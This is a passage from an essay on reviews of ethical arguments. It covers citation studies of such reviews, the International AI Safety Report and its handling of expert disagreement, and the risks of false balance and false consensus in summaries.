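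Uptake of the checklist seems modest so far. Twenty publications had cited *RESERVE (2023)*, the article that explains it, according to an undated count. Some reviewers use the checklist alongside other standards. Gomez-Virseda and Gastmans, for example, completed three checklists, including one for citation searching. Baby and colleagues name PRISMA as the standard for their review of reasons about gender-affirming surgery. *The concept of intersectionality in bioethics* refers to the checklist by its earlier name. Reviewers who cite a standard may not follow it fully, and even clinical reviewers who cite PRISMA often leave out some items.

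Reviewers of the AI debates should also report the date of the saved copy of each forum post, the exact version of any language model used in the coding, and their own links to AI companies and safety funders. Readers need this information whether or not a checklist includes it.

### Who uses these reviews

People who write reviews of arguments often say they want to inform policy. Nobile and colleagues tested whether such reviews do so by tracing their citations. They took 31 ethics reviews from 2010 to 2015 and searched Google Scholar between February and July 2020 for documents citing them. Of the 1,685 documents found, they kept the 1,092 that they could obtain, that they could read in English or German, and that actually cited one of the reviews. These contained 1,812 citations. One researcher classified each citation by purpose, and at least one other checked the result.

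| What the citing author did with the review | Share of citations |
|---|---|
| Used it to back up a statement, without discussing it | 47% |
| Mentioned that it exists | 35% |
| Compared, criticised or developed its content | 9% |
| Something else, such as adopting its method | 9% |

Only three of the 1,092 documents were guidelines or recommendations, or about one for every ten reviews. Nobile and colleagues conclude that reviews rarely serve the purpose their supporters most often give for them. They also think the low number makes Birchley and Ives's worry about policymakers look hypothetical.

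The figure is probably too low. National guidelines are often in the national language, and the study excluded 126 documents that weren't in English or German. A committee may also use a review without citing it. Three guidelines could matter more than several hundred articles if hospitals follow them. Nobile and colleagues had no comparison group of clinical reviews, so the study can't show how unusual the figure is.

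The post-trial access review, one of the 31 in the sample, was used in a way that a citation count would miss. An organiser of the 2013 revision of the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's principles for research on people, told Mertz and colleagues that the review's results had gone to the experts helping to draft the passage on access after a trial. The Declaration has no reference list, so it could not have cited the review. Mertz and colleagues, two of whom wrote the review, say they don't know whether it influenced the text, but most reviewers can't show that their work even reached people writing policy.

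The 47% is more troubling than the three guidelines. When authors cite a review to support a statement without discussing the review, they are using it as an authority, much as Birchley and Ives feared. Nobile and colleagues noticed authors citing reviews for well-known ethical principles that were not among the reviews' findings. They also looked at six publications that cited a review to support a recommendation. The review covered the recommendation in four of them and only partly covered it in the other two. Six cases are too few to estimate a rate, and nobody has yet checked the other citations this way.

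Reviewers of the AI debates should expect something similar. Most of their readers will probably be other researchers who want a source for one sentence. Before starting, a team that hopes to reach officials would do better to ask them which decision they face and when they have to make it.

### The International AI Safety Report

Officials who want a synthesis of evidence on AI safety already have the International AI Safety Report, which governments agreed to support at a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, chairs it. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with two short updates in between.

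More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition. A team of writers drafted it, and outside reviewers and an advisory panel commented. The panel had members from more than 30 countries and from bodies such as the European Union and the OECD. Bengio and the writers kept control of the text. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, by contrast, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

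The report describes what general-purpose AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how people can manage those risks, but makes no policy recommendations. The second edition concentrates on risks from the most capable systems and drops the first edition's chapters on privacy, copyright and the environment. The report covers harm to people and societies, so it leaves out the debate about moral status.

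Where experts disagree, the writers give the range of opinion. For example, they report that some experts find it implausible that AI systems could escape human control, while others find it likely. They add that the systems of early 2026 lacked the necessary abilities but were getting better at some of them. An official learns from this that experts disagree widely, but not how many hold each view or which premise divides them. The adversarial collaboration on AI risk, with only 22 participants, gave much more detail on that point.

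| | International AI Safety Report | Review of reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | What does the evidence show about capabilities, risks and safeguards? | Which reasons have authors given for and against a view? |
| Choice of sources | Experts' judgement | A search that others can repeat |
| Quality of evidence | The writers judge it as they go | Left to the reader |
| Disagreement | A range of expert opinion | Each reason, with its direction and whether the author accepts it |
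| Source of authority | The contributors' standing and governments' support | Published rules and codes |

The experts' method has a clear advantage for factual questions because experts can leave out a claim that an experiment has refuted, while a reviewer of reasons would still list it. But readers have to trust the experts' choice of sources because they cannot repeat it, and they have no codes to check.

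A report can also lose political support. According to press reports, the United States, which had taken part in the first edition, declined to back the second. Since most of the leading AI companies are American, this weakens that edition's claim to represent an international process, though it doesn't count against its evidence.

Critics from opposite sides could also object to the passage on loss of control. Barnett and colleagues, who find no evidence for the stories of doom, could say that an official chapter gives a speculative danger more credibility than it deserves. Someone who shares Christiano's view could say that a range from "implausible" to "likely" lets every government choose whichever end it prefers. The first objection is about false balance, and so is part of the second, because each side thinks the other's view gets too much space.

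### False balance and false consensus

False balance is the impression that two views have similar support when they do not. A list of reasons easily creates it, because each reason gets one line. Suppose a list about moral status includes Tomasik's view that programs that learn from rewards already matter morally to a very small degree, and also the opposing view that present machines have no interests that count. An official who reads the list could think that experts are evenly divided. Yet the median AI researcher in Dreksler and colleagues' survey saw a 1% chance that any AI system already had subjective experience.

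Reviewers could correct the impression by stating how many publications give each reason, but readers may then mistake frequency for strength. A survey asking specialists whether they accept each reason would be better, but reviewers would have to report the answers separately for each camp. The claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms might be a fringe view among writers on the Alignment Forum and an ordinary one at a conference on AI ethics, so a combined figure would mostly depend on whom the reviewers had asked.

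Reviewers should also keep unpopular reasons on the list. In the tournament on threats to humanity, both the superforecasters and the specialists thought AI was very unlikely to reach gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad as soon as it did. A review that excluded every reason most forecasters rejected would have left out the case for what happened.

The opposite failure is false consensus, in which a summary hides dissent. Of the 58 articles on conscientious objection that Gomez-Virseda and Gastmans reviewed, 26 (45%) reject a compromise. Some of these defend a nearly unlimited right to refuse, while others would allow no such right. Someone citing the review could truthfully write that most articles favour a compromise without mentioning either group.

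Averages can hide dissent even more thoroughly. In the adversarial collaboration, the final median estimate of the risk was 0.12% among the 11 sceptics and 20% among the 11 concerned participants. If the two groups' estimates did not overlap, the median of all 22 would fall between the highest sceptic's estimate and the lowest concerned participant's, and might be a figure that nobody believed. Reviewers should report both medians or, preferably, all 22 estimates.

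Drafting by committee can have the same effect without any arithmetic. Suppose 100 experts read a strongly worded sentence, each has a 5% chance of objecting, and any objection leads the writers to soften it. If the experts decide independently, the sentence has a 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, chance of surviving. Nearly every strong sentence would be softened, including the true ones, leaving a mild text that all 100 experts could accept. The International AI Safety Report's writers can overrule an objection, so the effect there should be weaker, but outsiders cannot see which sentences they softened or why.

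Judges deal with this problem by publishing dissents. Contributors to a review could likewise sign a paragraph stating which claim they reject and why. This would work less well for a review of published texts, whose authors do not take part in the review, though reviewers could invite a few of them to reply.

The dissent also has to appear in the abstract. If nearly half of all citations use a review to support a single statement, many of the people citing it may have read little beyond the abstract. They would find it hard to cite a review as evidence of consensus if its abstract reported that 32 articles supported a compromise, 18 supported a nearly unlimited right to refuse and eight opposed any such right.
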